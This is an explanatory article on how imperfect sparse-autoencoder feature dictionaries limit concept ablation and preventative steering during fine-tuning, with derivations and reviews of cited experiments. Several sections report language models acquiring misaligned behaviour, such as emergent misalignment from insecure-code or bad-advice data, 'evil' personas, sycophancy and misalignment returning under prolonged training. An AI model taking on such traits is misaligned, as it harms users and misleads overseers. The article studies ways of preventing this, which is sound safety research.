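# How imperfect feature dictionaries limit training by concept ablation and steering

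## What is a feature dictionary, and what do ablation and steering do with it?

Concept ablation and steering change what a language model does by editing the numbers it computes internally, rather than its prompts or its training data. Ablation removes a chosen concept from those numbers, and steering adds one. Most published work makes the edit at inference, when a finished model generates text. A smaller body of work makes it during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, so that the model may learn the task without picking up an unwanted trait.

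In either setting, someone must first find the concept inside the model. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite the model's internal numbers as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. This set is the feature dictionary, and each direction in it is a feature. An edit that relies on the dictionary can target a concept only as accurately as the chosen features represent it, and features do not always match the concepts people have in mind.

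### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. The activation, written h, is a vector, or an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the main pathway for these vectors is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer multiplies the stream by a matrix to get its input (reading) and adds its output back (writing). The stream itself does no processing, so whatever one layer writes stays until another layer cancels it. An edit at one layer therefore reaches every later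 layer, but any of those layers can write back what the edit removed.

The linear representation hypothesis makes editing look feasible. It holds that each concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". If the hypothesis is right, removing a concept means subtracting its scaled direction from the activation.

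Finding a concept's direction is harder, because models appear to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues reported that the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. They calculated that, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the preceding layers contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model packs concepts into nearly perpendicular directions. This would work because few concepts are present on any one token. Individual neurons then respond to mixtures of concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

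Not everyone accepts the hypothesis in full. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) lists the main counterexamples: circular representations in the Mistral and Llama models, which need more than one dimension, and "onion-like" representations in synthetic recurrent networks, which do not fit in any linear subspace. The paper also cites the argument that the evidence supports only a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts are represented linearly and others are not. Speaking of "the direction of a concept" assumes that the concept is represented linearly.

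### How a sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary

The autoencoder works in two steps. Its encoder turns the activation h into a much longer vector z:

z = σ(E h + a)

Here E is a matrix, a is a constant vector (a bias), and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. The decoder then rebuilds an approximation of the activation, written ĥ:

ĥ = D z + b = b + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

The columns d₁, d₂, … of the matrix D are the dictionary's directions, b is another bias, and zᵢ is the activation strength of feature i on this token. A feature is active where its strength is positive and silent where it is zero. The difference between the activation and its rebuilt version is the reconstruction error:

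e = h − ĥ

Training adjusts E, D and the biases to make a two-part loss small:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

The squared term penalises error. S(z) penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Designs differ mainly in σ and S. Bricken and colleagues used a ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero, and penalised the sum of the strengths. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used a JumpReLU, which zeroes every entry below a threshold learned separately for each feature, and penalised the number of active features. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest entries and needs no S(z) term.

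The sparsity requirement is needed because the dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, so without it infinitely many different sums would give the same activation. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. *Gemma Scope*, which Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released for the company's Gemma 2 models, has more than 400 autoencoders in its main set, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to about a million features. Lieberum and colleagues rescale every decoder direction to length one after each training step, so that zᵢ is the length of feature i's contribution.

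*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats a feature as a pair of encoder weights, which determine when the feature is active, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the stream. The two can point in different directions. The loss has no term for concepts or for the model's behaviour. People label features afterwards, usually by reading the texts on which they are most active, so a label describes when a feature is active better than it describes what the feature adds to the stream.

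### Sparsity against reconstruction

Two numbers usually summarise a dictionary. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

FVU = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

FVU is zero when reconstruction is perfect and one when the autoencoder does no better than the constant guess. Raising λ lowers L0 and raises FVU, because fewer directions have to account for the same activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that the curve relating L0 and FVU is smooth, with no bend to indicate a natural choice of λ, and presents this as tentative evidence against a single correct decomposition.

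Chanin and Garriga-Alonso dispute the idea that L0 is a free choice. They built artificial activations from 50 known directions, of which 11 were present on average, and trained an autoencoder with L0 held at 5. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder with the true directions and the same L0. The trained autoencoder did better by blending directions that often occurred together, so that each of its few active features covered part of several concepts. The experiment involved no language model and no intervention, but it shows a problem with using reconstruction error to choose between dictionaries, since a dictionary with wrong features can have lower error than the correct one when L0 is too low.

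FVU can also hide a large error because it weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which one direction, the first principal component, accounts for most of the variance. If that direction's share is w, and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, the FVU over the remaining directions is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported figure. Their dictionaries for the model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that one direction unexplained.

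A more practical test replaces h with ĥ while the model runs and measures how much worse it predicts the next token. Lieberum and colleagues did this at inference and found that predictions worsened more when they replaced the residual stream than when they replaced the outputs of individual sublayers, though FVU was roughly comparable. They suspect this is because every later layer depends on the stream, so even a small error there matters. Sparsity can also affect the two measures differently. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. A larger L0 hardly changed the variance explained but generally preserved more of the model's performance when ĥ replaced h, again at inference.

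### Three operations

By the definition of the error, every activation equals its bias, its feature contributions and its error added together:

h = b + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ + e

**Zeroing a feature.** Set the strength zⱼ of feature j to zero and leave every other term alone, including e. The result is

h′ = h − zⱼ dⱼ

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) both use this form. Keeping e matters because without it, the model would run on the reconstruction minus one feature, and the effect of the ablation would be mixed with the effect of everything the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. Zeroing also has no strength to tune, which is the reason *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) gives for using it. A variant, mean ablation, replaces zⱼ with a fixed reference value r instead of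 zero and so adds (r − zⱼ) dⱼ.

Zeroing a feature can have a sizeable and specific effect. Liu and Deng zeroed features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B at inference, choosing features whose decoder direction pointed to a coherent group of output tokens. The score of the feature's top token moved by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features of matched size. They tested each feature on the prompt that activated it most, the most favourable case.

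A large effect does not always show that the model was using the feature's concept, however. In the models with one dominant direction, Delisle and Tan found that several features jointly rebuild it, and that the parts of those features pointing elsewhere cancel one another. Zeroing one of them breaks the cancellation. When they removed only the part outside the dominant direction, in four models at inference, they reproduced 88–100% of the average damage from removing the whole feature. (They zeroed features within the reconstruction, without adding the error back.)

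**Projecting directions out.** The second operation ignores the encoder. For one unit direction v it subtracts whatever component the activation has along v, so that h′ = h − (h·v) v. For several directions the formula is

h′ = (I − VVᵀ) h

where I is the identity matrix and the columns of V are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and all are perpendicular to one another. Decoder directions are generally not perpendicular, so anyone who wants to project out a group of features must first compute an orthonormal set that spans the same space. Otherwise the formula would subtract the part that two overlapping features share more than once.

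**Steering.** The third operation adds a fixed multiple of a direction:

h′ = h + α v

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computes v without a dictionary, by taking the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, and adds it to the residual stream at inference. With a dictionary, v is the decoder direction of a chosen feature. This is how He and colleagues steered Qwen3 models towards refusing requests, also at inference. Unlike the two forms of ablation, steering needs a value for α, and *Angular Steering* (2025) notes that steering results are sensitive to that choice.

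All three operations move the activation along a direction, but by different amounts. For example, suppose a dictionary in two dimensions has one feature along each axis and no biases, and the feature of interest has the direction d = (1, 0). The feature's encoder outputs the horizontal coordinate, or zero if that coordinate is below a threshold of 1. Token A has the activation (3, 2), so the feature is active with strength 3. Token B has the activation (0.8, 2), whose horizontal coordinate is below the threshold, so the feature is inactive.

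| Operation | Multiple of d added | Token A, from (3, 2) | Token B, from (0.8, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing the feature | −z | (0, 2) | (0.8, 2) |
| Projecting out d | −(h·d) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Steering with α = −3 | −3 | (0, 2) | (−2.2, 2) |

Zeroing, projection and steering give the same result on token A. Zeroing doesn't change token B, because the remaining 0.8 is part of the reconstruction error, which zeroing preserves by design. Projection removes the horizontal component from both tokens, whether or not the feature was active. Steering overshoots on token B because it subtracts the same amount from every token.

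Zeroing a feature depends on both its encoder and its decoder direction. If the encoder fails to fire on a token that carries the concept, zeroing leaves the concept in place, however accurate the decoder direction is. Projection and steering need only the direction, but they also alter tokens where the concept is absent. These differences also apply during fine-tuning, when the model's weights can adjust to the operation.

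### Leakage and collateral damage

An ablation can leave some of the concept behind, and it can also remove something people wanted to keep. Both errors have a simple measure when the ablation is a projection.

Let c be a unit vector in the direction of the target concept. The quantity ‖Vᵀc‖² is the share of c's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the removed directions. Leakage is the rest:

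leakage = 1 − ‖Vᵀc‖²

It is zero when the removed directions fully contain the concept and one when they miss it altogether. Let g be a unit vector for something worth keeping, such as a skill that the task needs. Then

collateral damage = ‖Vᵀg‖²

which is zero when the ablation does not touch g and one when it erases g completely.

Suppose, in two dimensions again, that the concept points along c = (0.8, 0.6), and the closest entry in the dictionary is d = (1, 0), about 37 degrees away. Projecting out d removes 0.8² = 64% of the concept's squared length, so leakage is 0.36. It also removes 0.6² = 36% of the squared length of g = (0.6, −0.8), a direction perpendicular to the concept that we want to keep, so collateral damage is 0.36. If the dictionary had an entry exactly along c, projecting out that entry instead would make both numbers zero.

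Adding features to V can lower leakage but never raise it, and can raise collateral damage but never lower it. When k directions are removed from a space of n dimensions, a random direction loses on average k/n of its squared length, which is only 1% for 20 directions out of 2,000. But the directions people care about are seldom random with respect to the concept. If g and c overlap, with a dot product of 0.3 for example, then even a perfect removal of c removes 9% of g's squared length, and a better dictionary can't prevent that loss.

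For zeroing, the leakage formula underestimates how much of the concept survives. If a feature's direction matches c exactly, the formula gives a leakage of zero, yet the whole concept remains on every token where the feature is inactive. Steering adds a push rather than removing anything, and the squared overlap (v·g)² is the share of the push's squared length that lies along g.

Both measures are linear and describe a single layer. They assume that the concept has one known direction, but in practice c is an estimate. The concept can still be readable when leakage is low. In the example above, an activation that contains the concept with strength s has a vertical component of 0.6s both before and after the projection, so a later layer that relies on the vertical coordinate receives the same input. A later layer can also detect the concept from other directions that tend to accompany it.

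Later layers can also rebuild what an earlier edit removed, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) projects its direction out at all of the model's 80 layers during inference. This reduced the response mode under study, which the paper counts as "derails", but did not eliminate it. Derails fell from 21 to 9 of 50 completions in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 of 50 in the other.

Four faults in a dictionary can raise these numbers. First, part of the concept may lie in the reconstruction error, where no feature represents it. Second, the concept may be spread across several features, so removing one leaves the others in place. This can happen because the dictionary divides the concept among narrower features (feature splitting), or because a general feature fails to fire where a more specific one has taken over its role (feature absorption). Third, a feature may be polysemantic, meaning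 it responds to or causes several unrelated things, so removing it removes all of them. Fourth, a feature's label may be wrong or missing, so people ablate the wrong entry or never find the right one.

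## How does ablating or steering a concept during fine-tuning change what a model learns?

Editing a model's activations during fine-tuning has a lasting effect because the training algorithm uses the edited activations to compute every weight update. An edit at inference affects only the text the model is generating at the time. Concept ablation fine-tuning and preventative steering both rely on the lasting effect. They apply the edit during training and remove it before the model goes into use, so any benefit must come from how the edit changed what the model learned.

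### The training loop

Concept ablation fine-tuning and preventative steering both start from one or more directions for the unwanted concept. Ablation removes those directions from the activation, while steering adds a direction for the unwanted trait.

The studies of preventative steering discussed here use persona vectors, which need no dictionary. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) built theirs with a procedure they credit to the 2025 paper that introduced persona vectors. The model answers a set of questions twice, once when instructed to show a trait (to be "evil", for example) and once under an ordinary instruction. A second model judges the answers and keeps only the pairs where the trait appears in the first answer but not the second. The persona vector is the average activation over the trait answers minus the average over the ordinary answers.

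Grant and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, on answers that showed the trait. At every training step they added the vector v, multiplied by a strength ε, to each token's activation at layer 20. They trained only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's frozen weights. After training, they tested the model without v.

### Why a projection blocks learning along the removed directions

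Fine-tuning lowers a loss L, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token in the training data. It computes the derivative of L with respect to each weight and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers L. The derivatives for weights in and below a given layer are all computed from ∂L/∂h, the gradient of L with respect to that layer's activation h.

Suppose the edit at that layer is the projection h′ = (I − VVᵀ)h. Every later computation depends on h only through h′, so the chain rule gives

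∂L/∂h = (I − VVᵀ) ∂L/∂h′

The columns of V are orthonormal, so VᵀV = I. Multiplying both sides by Vᵀ gives

Vᵀ ∂L/∂h = (Vᵀ − VᵀVVᵀ) ∂L/∂h′ = 0

The gradient has no component along the removed directions, because the projection deletes any small change to h along V before it can affect the loss.

If a matrix W writes Wx into the stream at this layer, its gradient is (∂L/∂h)xᵀ. This is zero along V, so gradient descent doesn't train W to write the concept. If a matrix U in the next layer reads h′, its gradient is a column vector times h′ᵀ. Since h′ᵀV is also zero, U doesn't learn to respond to the concept either, if we ignore normalisation.

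Zeroing a feature gives weaker protection. Let wⱼ be the row of the encoder matrix E that computes the strength of feature j. On a token where the feature is active, zeroing it gives

dⱼ·∂L/∂h = (1 − wⱼ·dⱼ)(dⱼ·∂L/∂h′)

The gradient along the decoder direction disappears only if wⱼ·dⱼ equals one. On a token where the feature is inactive, the whole gradient passes through. Training can therefore strengthen the concept on tokens where the encoder misses it, at least until the feature activates there.

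Even a projection leaves the model several ways to learn the concept. Any part of the concept outside V still receives a gradient, so the leakage described in the previous section also lets training signal through. Later layers can write the concept back along V, just as they can at inference. Layers before the edit can use the concept and pass on the result in some other form.

The activation can also drift along V without any gradient in that direction. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to the weights up to the edit. For a single token, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes h by approximately

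Δh ≈ −η J Jᵀ ∂L/∂h

Grant and colleagues derive a fuller version with similar terms for the other tokens. Putting in the blocked gradient gives the movement along V:

VᵀΔh ≈ −η Vᵀ J Jᵀ (I − VVᵀ) ∂L/∂h′

This is zero if JJᵀ is a multiple of the identity, as it is for a single matrix that writes straight into the stream. It generally isn't when there are several layers below the edit, so weights that change for other reasons also move h along V. Adam-family optimisers, which Grant and colleagues and many others use for fine-tuning, also rescale each weight's gradient separately, so a step can have a component along V that the gradient lacks. While the projection is on, this drift doesn't affect the loss, so training doesn't correct it. Later layers first receive the drift when the projection is removed, and it could then strengthen or weaken the trait.

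Some evidence suggests that behaviour can change during training while an edit along one direction stays largely intact. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built a steering direction into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model. In some runs the original behaviour largely came back. Over 20 runs, though, the weights recovered on average only 0.4% of their original pattern along the steering direction, and never more than 2%. Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along that direction as along random ones, but the changes were nearly perpendicular to those that would have reversed the edit. Although the experiment did not hold an ablation in place during training, it shows that protecting one direction does not guarantee that the behaviour people associate with it will stay the same.

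### Why preventative steering adds the unwanted trait

Adding a harmful trait to prevent a harmful trait sounds backwards. A model with a single number shows why it can work. Let w be the amount of the trait that the weights produce, ε the amount that steering adds, and τ the amount that best fits the training data. The loss is

L = ½(w + ε − τ)²

and its derivative with respect to w is w + ε − τ. Training stops changing w when it reaches τ − ε.

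If τ = 3 and w starts at 0, training without steering raises w to 3. With ε = 3, the steering already supplies all of the trait in the data, so the derivative is zero and w stays at 0. Removing the steering then leaves a model without the trait. Subtracting the trait during training, with ε = −3, raises w to 6 because the weights have to make up for the subtraction. An ε of 5 overshoots, and w falls to −2.

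Grant and colleagues found the same change of sign in a real model. At the start of fine-tuning on "evil" answers, gradient descent would have moved the layer-20 activation slightly towards the evil persona vector, with an average cosine of 0.0122. With the vector added at ε = 2, the cosine was −0.0214, so training pushed the activation away from the vector. After they removed the vector, a judge model scored the models for evil on a scale from 0 to 100. It gave the ordinarily fine-tuned model 91.7, the model steered at ε = 2 33.3, and the model steered at ε = 9 2.8. The effect depended on the vector's direction, since a random vector of the same length as the evil one at ε = 2 left 98% of the trait in place.

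The steered model's activations also settled, as the formula predicts. Their average position along the evil vector, measured with steering turned off, moved from −22.8 to about −30 and stayed there. Ordinary fine-tuning moved it the other way, to −16.8. Only the differences between these values are meaningful. In runs with ε between 100 and 5,000, however, the activations swung out of their normal range and the model produced gibberish.

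If the single-number model were accurate, any ε above the value that minimises the initial loss would leave the language model with less of the trait than it started with. In the experiment the loss was lowest at ε = 0.75, yet the language model that Grant and colleagues trained at ε = 1 still scored 63.3 for evil. It must have learned much of the trait in some way that a single vector at a single layer did not offset. Grant and colleagues reach a similar view from other evidence, and describe the change of sign as one of several causes of the protection.

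Steering during training can also keep a model from learning unrelated traits. When the evil answers were also written entirely in capital letters, ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to write 99.4% of its letters as capitals. Steering with the evil vector at ε = 2 reduced this to 50.8%. At ε = 3 and above, the model hardly learned the evil trait, but steering also kept it from learning to write in capitals.

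Steering at inference can also suppress a trait, so the practical case for preventative steering depends on the side effects of each method. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) traces the recommendation of the training-time method to follow-up experiments by Chen and Arditi. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. Learning unfamiliar facts tends to make a model more likely to invent things, so the experiment compared two ways of preventing this. Both added or subtracted a hallucination vector at all layers, at the strength that returned hallucination to its level before fine-tuning.

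| Condition | When steering was on | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | never | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | never | 93% |
| Preventative steering | during fine-tuning only | 79% |
| Inference-time steering | at inference only | 37% |

At the same level of hallucination, steering during training reduced new knowledge by 14 percentage points, while steering at inference reduced it by 56. Steering at inference also lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while steering during training largely preserved them. A plausible reason is that the weights can adapt to an edit that is present during training, but not to one first applied at inference.

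In a further experiment, the model trained on harmless medical data with preventative steering. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to around zero. In the single-number model, this is the case where w starts close to τ, and any positive ε drives w down. The side effect was welcome, but the same mechanism would remove a useful trait if the vector contained one. General test scores can miss such changes. Tang and colleagues found that preventative steering could alter how often models refuse harmful requests while barely changing MMLU scores.

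These vectors come from directly comparing trait and non-trait answers, and none is an SAE feature. The results show what adding such a vector during training can do, but not how well a dictionary's nearest feature would work in its place.

### When an imperfect ablation may be enough

Ablating with an imperfect dictionary could still help, because training data often permit more than one solution and the ablation may only need to slow the learning of the harmful one, not make it impossible. For example, a model trained on insecure code can lower its loss by learning to write insecure code when someone requests code, or by becoming a generally harmful assistant that writes insecure code among other things. If an ablation makes the harmful solution slower to learn than the narrow one, the narrow one may lower the loss first and leave little gradient for learning anything else.

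The counter-argument is that training is an optimisation process, so it can strengthen any part of the concept that the ablation leaves in place.

A small calculation shows when each argument holds. Let s be the strength of the unwanted concept in h, along its own unit direction c, and let b be the contribution of the intended solution, which we suppose the projection does not touch. Both start at zero. A later layer that reads along c receives only ℓs, where ℓ is the leakage. The loss is

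L = ½(ℓs + b − τ)²

The derivative with respect to s is ℓ times the derivative with respect to b, so s grows ℓ times as fast as b. When the loss reaches zero, s = ℓτ/(1 + ℓ²). If the intended solution can't fit the data at all, b stays at zero and s rises until ℓs = τ, so s = τ/ℓ. It approaches this value at a rate proportional to ℓ², and the last column of the table shows how long this takes relative to training without an ablation.

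| Leakage ℓ | Final s if both solutions can fit the data | Final s if only the unwanted one can | Relative time in the latter case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no ablation) | 0.50τ | τ | 1 |
| 0.36 | 0.32τ | 2.8τ | 7.7 |
| 0.10 | 0.10τ | 10τ | 100 |

If a model can fit the training data with or without the unwanted concept, even a crude ablation during fine-tuning reduces how strongly it learns that concept. If it can fit the data only by using the concept, a partial ablation delays the learning, which is all a short training run would show. With longer training, the concept becomes stronger than it would have under ordinary fine-tuning, because the weights compensate for the part that the projection removes.

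Testing the model with the ablation still on can also understate how strongly the concept will affect later layers once the ablation is off. In this calculation, at a leakage of 0.36, later layers receive 0.36s during training and the full s afterwards, nearly three times as much. This assumes that the model strengthens the concept along c itself. If it learned to write only along the part of c that lies outside V, switching the ablation off would release nothing extra. Real training probably mixes the two, and real losses are not this simple, so the calculation is only an illustration and can't be used to predict how a particular model will behave.

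Grant and colleagues came close to testing whether blocking a gradient protects a model. During one pass through a training set of evil answers, they manipulated the gradient along the evil persona vector at the output of every layer. Deleting that component made almost no difference, since the final evil score was 89.6, compared with 90.0 for ordinary training. Forcing the component always to push against the trait lowered the score to 0.5. When they forced it to push towards the trait, the score rose to 96.1, and it reached 97.7 even when the training data were harmless. The same manipulations along a random direction had no such effects.

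The direction clearly matters to how the model acquires the trait, but removing its gradient did not prevent the model from acquiring it. This is a reason for caution about concept ablation fine-tuning, but it doesn't refute the method, because the experiment differed from it in two ways. First, Grant and colleagues changed only the backward pass, which computes gradients, so the later layers still received the evil direction and could learn to respond to it. A projection in the forward pass would have prevented this. Second, the training answers were evil, so the model had no intended solution to learn instead. This is the case in the table where only the unwanted solution fits the data.

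Pushing against the trait instead of deleting it can also damage the model. When Grant and colleagues kept up the forced push for three epochs, the activation's position along the vector went from −22.8 to −859.8 and the model's answers became incoherent. Preventative steering avoids this at moderate strengths because its push weakens as the weights adapt.

When the data permit an intended solution, whether blocking features helps can depend on which features are blocked. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text, while blocking selected SAE features at layer 11. Blocking features related to artefacts in the records improved prediction compared with standard fine-tuning, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made it worse. Blocking the wrong features can thus remove the intended solution instead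 of the unwanted one. Because the number of blocked features was the same in both cases, the improvement is unlikely to have come simply from restricting the model.

The clearest evidence for the counter-argument comes from a related method in *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026), which adds a penalty to the loss instead of editing activations. The penalty applies when a selected SAE feature becomes stronger than it is on the same text in a frozen copy of the original model, or weaker if the feature's decline goes with misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six narrow datasets, mostly of bad advice, which normally cause emergent misalignment. The penalty reduced the misalignment by 93% on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14% relative to training without the penalty.

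With prolonged fine-tuning, however, misaligned behaviour returned even though the penalty was still applied. Ustaomeroglu and Qu present evidence that the model had shifted to other features or layers that served a similar function. This matches the expectation that an incomplete block only delays the behaviour, but a penalty is a different operation from a projection, and we can't tell from this result how long a projection would work.

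### Results for ablation during fine-tuning

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) directly compares ablating features at inference with ablating them during training. The models were fine-tuned on examples of vulnerable code under a warning such as "DO NOT USE", and they learned the code despite the warning. After this fine-tuning, 76.7% of a model's outputs contained the vulnerable patterns, compared with 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without warnings and 16.7% before any fine-tuning.

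To find features behind this behaviour, Enkhbayar used a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. He selected four that were unusually active when the model produced vulnerable code and that had passed a statistical filter to remove spurious features. Clamping the four to zero at inference left the rate of vulnerable code at 88%, while fine-tuning with them clamped to zero reduced it to 0%.

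Enkhbayar attributes the failure at inference to redundancy: other features and pathways compensate for the missing four. That makes the success during training harder to explain, because the same pathways should have let the model learn the vulnerable code with the four features clamped. The model may have learned the secure code in the training mix instead because that was faster than learning the vulnerable code through the remaining pathways. A less favourable possibility is that the four features had little to do with producing the vulnerable code and the extra fine-tuning removed the behaviour by itself. Multiplying the features by two or five at inference had no significant effect on the rate either. A run with four other features clamped, or with none, would separate these explanations, but Enkhbayar reports neither.

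The paper also has only one author and tests only models with at most 3 billion parameters. The behavioural experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and the feature analysis used Gemma-2-2B, so the rates quoted above don't provide a clear baseline for the 88%. Enkhbayar calls the loss on HumanEval, a test of coding ability, "modest" but gives no figure for it. The fall from 88% to 0% is large enough to be worth repeating with proper controls, but it isn't yet strong evidence.

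The original work on concept ablation fine-tuning used larger models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) credit the method with a roughly tenfold reduction in emergent misalignment on two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. They also say it achieves a better trade-off between task performance and alignment than their own proposal, stopping training early.

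Schreiber and Goldstein note that the method requires someone to train a sparse autoencoder for each model and a person to interpret its features, and that nobody has tested it on other model families or much larger models. The lack of tests on larger models matters because, in their own experiments on 12 open models, fine-tuning on insecure code consistently produced emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The two models behind the tenfold figure are far smaller, in a range where they found the effect less consistent. The figure is also their summary of someone else's result, and they favour a different method. It indicates that features from a real dictionary can help considerably, but not how much a better dictionary would add.

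### Steering inside reinforcement learning, and training the features' scales

Fine-tuning can also use rewards instead of example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If the model almost never shows a wanted behaviour, there is little to reward. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, address this by steering the model while it generates the training answers. For each question they sample a group of answers at several steering strengths, some towards the behaviour and some away from it. Each answer g receives the reward

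r = r₀ + αβ

where r₀ measures whether it is correct, β is the steering strength that produced it, and α sets how much the behaviour counts. The update then raises the probability of the better answers in the model without steering.

This last step is the reverse of preventative steering. Preventative steering applies the vector while the loss is computed, so training shifts the weights less towards the trait. In VSPO, the unsteered model learns to reproduce answers that needed the vector, so training builds the trait into the weights. Whether steering during training instils or prevents a behaviour therefore depends on whether the vector is present when the loss is computed, as well as on the vector's sign.

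Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in this way to give expert-level explanations on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions across many subjects. A judge's score for expertise rose from 26.3 to 64.3, and accuracy rose from 44.0% to 75.4%. Rewarding expertise directly, without steered answers, produced an expertise score of 30.6 and accuracy of 63.5%. The steering vector came from 200 pairs of answers that a stronger model had rewritten in contrasting styles, so this experiment didn't use a feature dictionary either.

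Zhang and colleagues name vector quality as a key limitation, since a weak vector may fail to produce useful answers to reward. A poorly aimed vector is a more serious problem because the reward formula gives credit for the steering strength β without checking whether the behaviour appeared. If the vector also carries some unrelated property, answers with more of that property receive more reward, and training builds that property into the weights unless it makes the answers less correct.

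It is also possible to make the dictionary itself the thing that training adjusts. Each feature receives a trainable scale factor kᵢ, and the edited activation is

h′ = h + Σᵢ (kᵢ − 1) zᵢ dᵢ

A factor of one leaves the feature unchanged, zero ablates it and two doubles it. The model's own weights can stay frozen, and the factors still apply when people use the model. The method is appealing because anyone can see from the factors which features the training data strengthened or weakened, provided that the labels are right. It is still a prototype, and no one has yet shown that it helps on real tasks.

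The gradient for each factor, with the feature strengths held fixed, is

∂L/∂kᵢ = zᵢ (dᵢ · ∂L/∂h′)

summed over tokens. It is zero wherever the feature is silent, so rare features learn slowly and from few examples. And because the factors multiply only the feature contributions, training cannot change anything in the reconstruction error e.

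## What passes through the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct?

Anyone who edits a model through a sparse autoencoder has to decide what to do with the reconstruction error e. Zeroing a feature, in the form described earlier, keeps the error. The alternative is to run the model on the edited reconstruction, which drops it:

h′ = ĥ − zⱼ dⱼ = h − e − zⱼ dⱼ

The two results differ by exactly the error e. Keeping the error passes any component it has along the unwanted concept on to later layers. Dropping it removes that component, but also removes everything else in e, including information that the model's performance depends on.

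In the earlier two-dimensional example, the encoder missed a horizontal coordinate of 0.8 on token B. Zeroing the feature left the token at (0.8, 2), whereas dropping the error would move it to (0, 2). Dropping the error does no harm in the example because the error contains only the concept, but in a real model the error contains much more than that.

### The cost of dropping the error

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4. When they ran the model on the reconstruction at inference, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a common measure of quality called loss recovered:

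loss recovered = 1 − (L(ĥ) − L(h)) ÷ (L(0) − L(h))

L is the model's next-token loss when it runs on the activation in brackets. Replacing the residual stream with zeros ruins the model's predictions, so the denominator is very large and even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

Dictionaries for smaller models can also score well while their reconstructions considerably worsen the model's predictions. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two dictionaries for Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, one on web text and one on chatbot conversations. Each recovered 96–97% of the loss when tested on the kind of text it was trained on, but the web-text reconstruction still raised the loss by 0.28 and the chat reconstruction by 0.39. A rise of 0.39 increases the model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between, by 48%.

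The damage from removing the error depends on where the error is. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders throughout Pythia-70M, a small language model, and found that the errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance. Removing the residual-stream errors at inference severely disrupted the model's ability to match verbs to their subjects, while removing the errors in the attention and MLP sublayers did less harm. *RelP* (2025) reports the same pattern, and Lieberum and colleagues' findings for the Gemma models are consistent with it.

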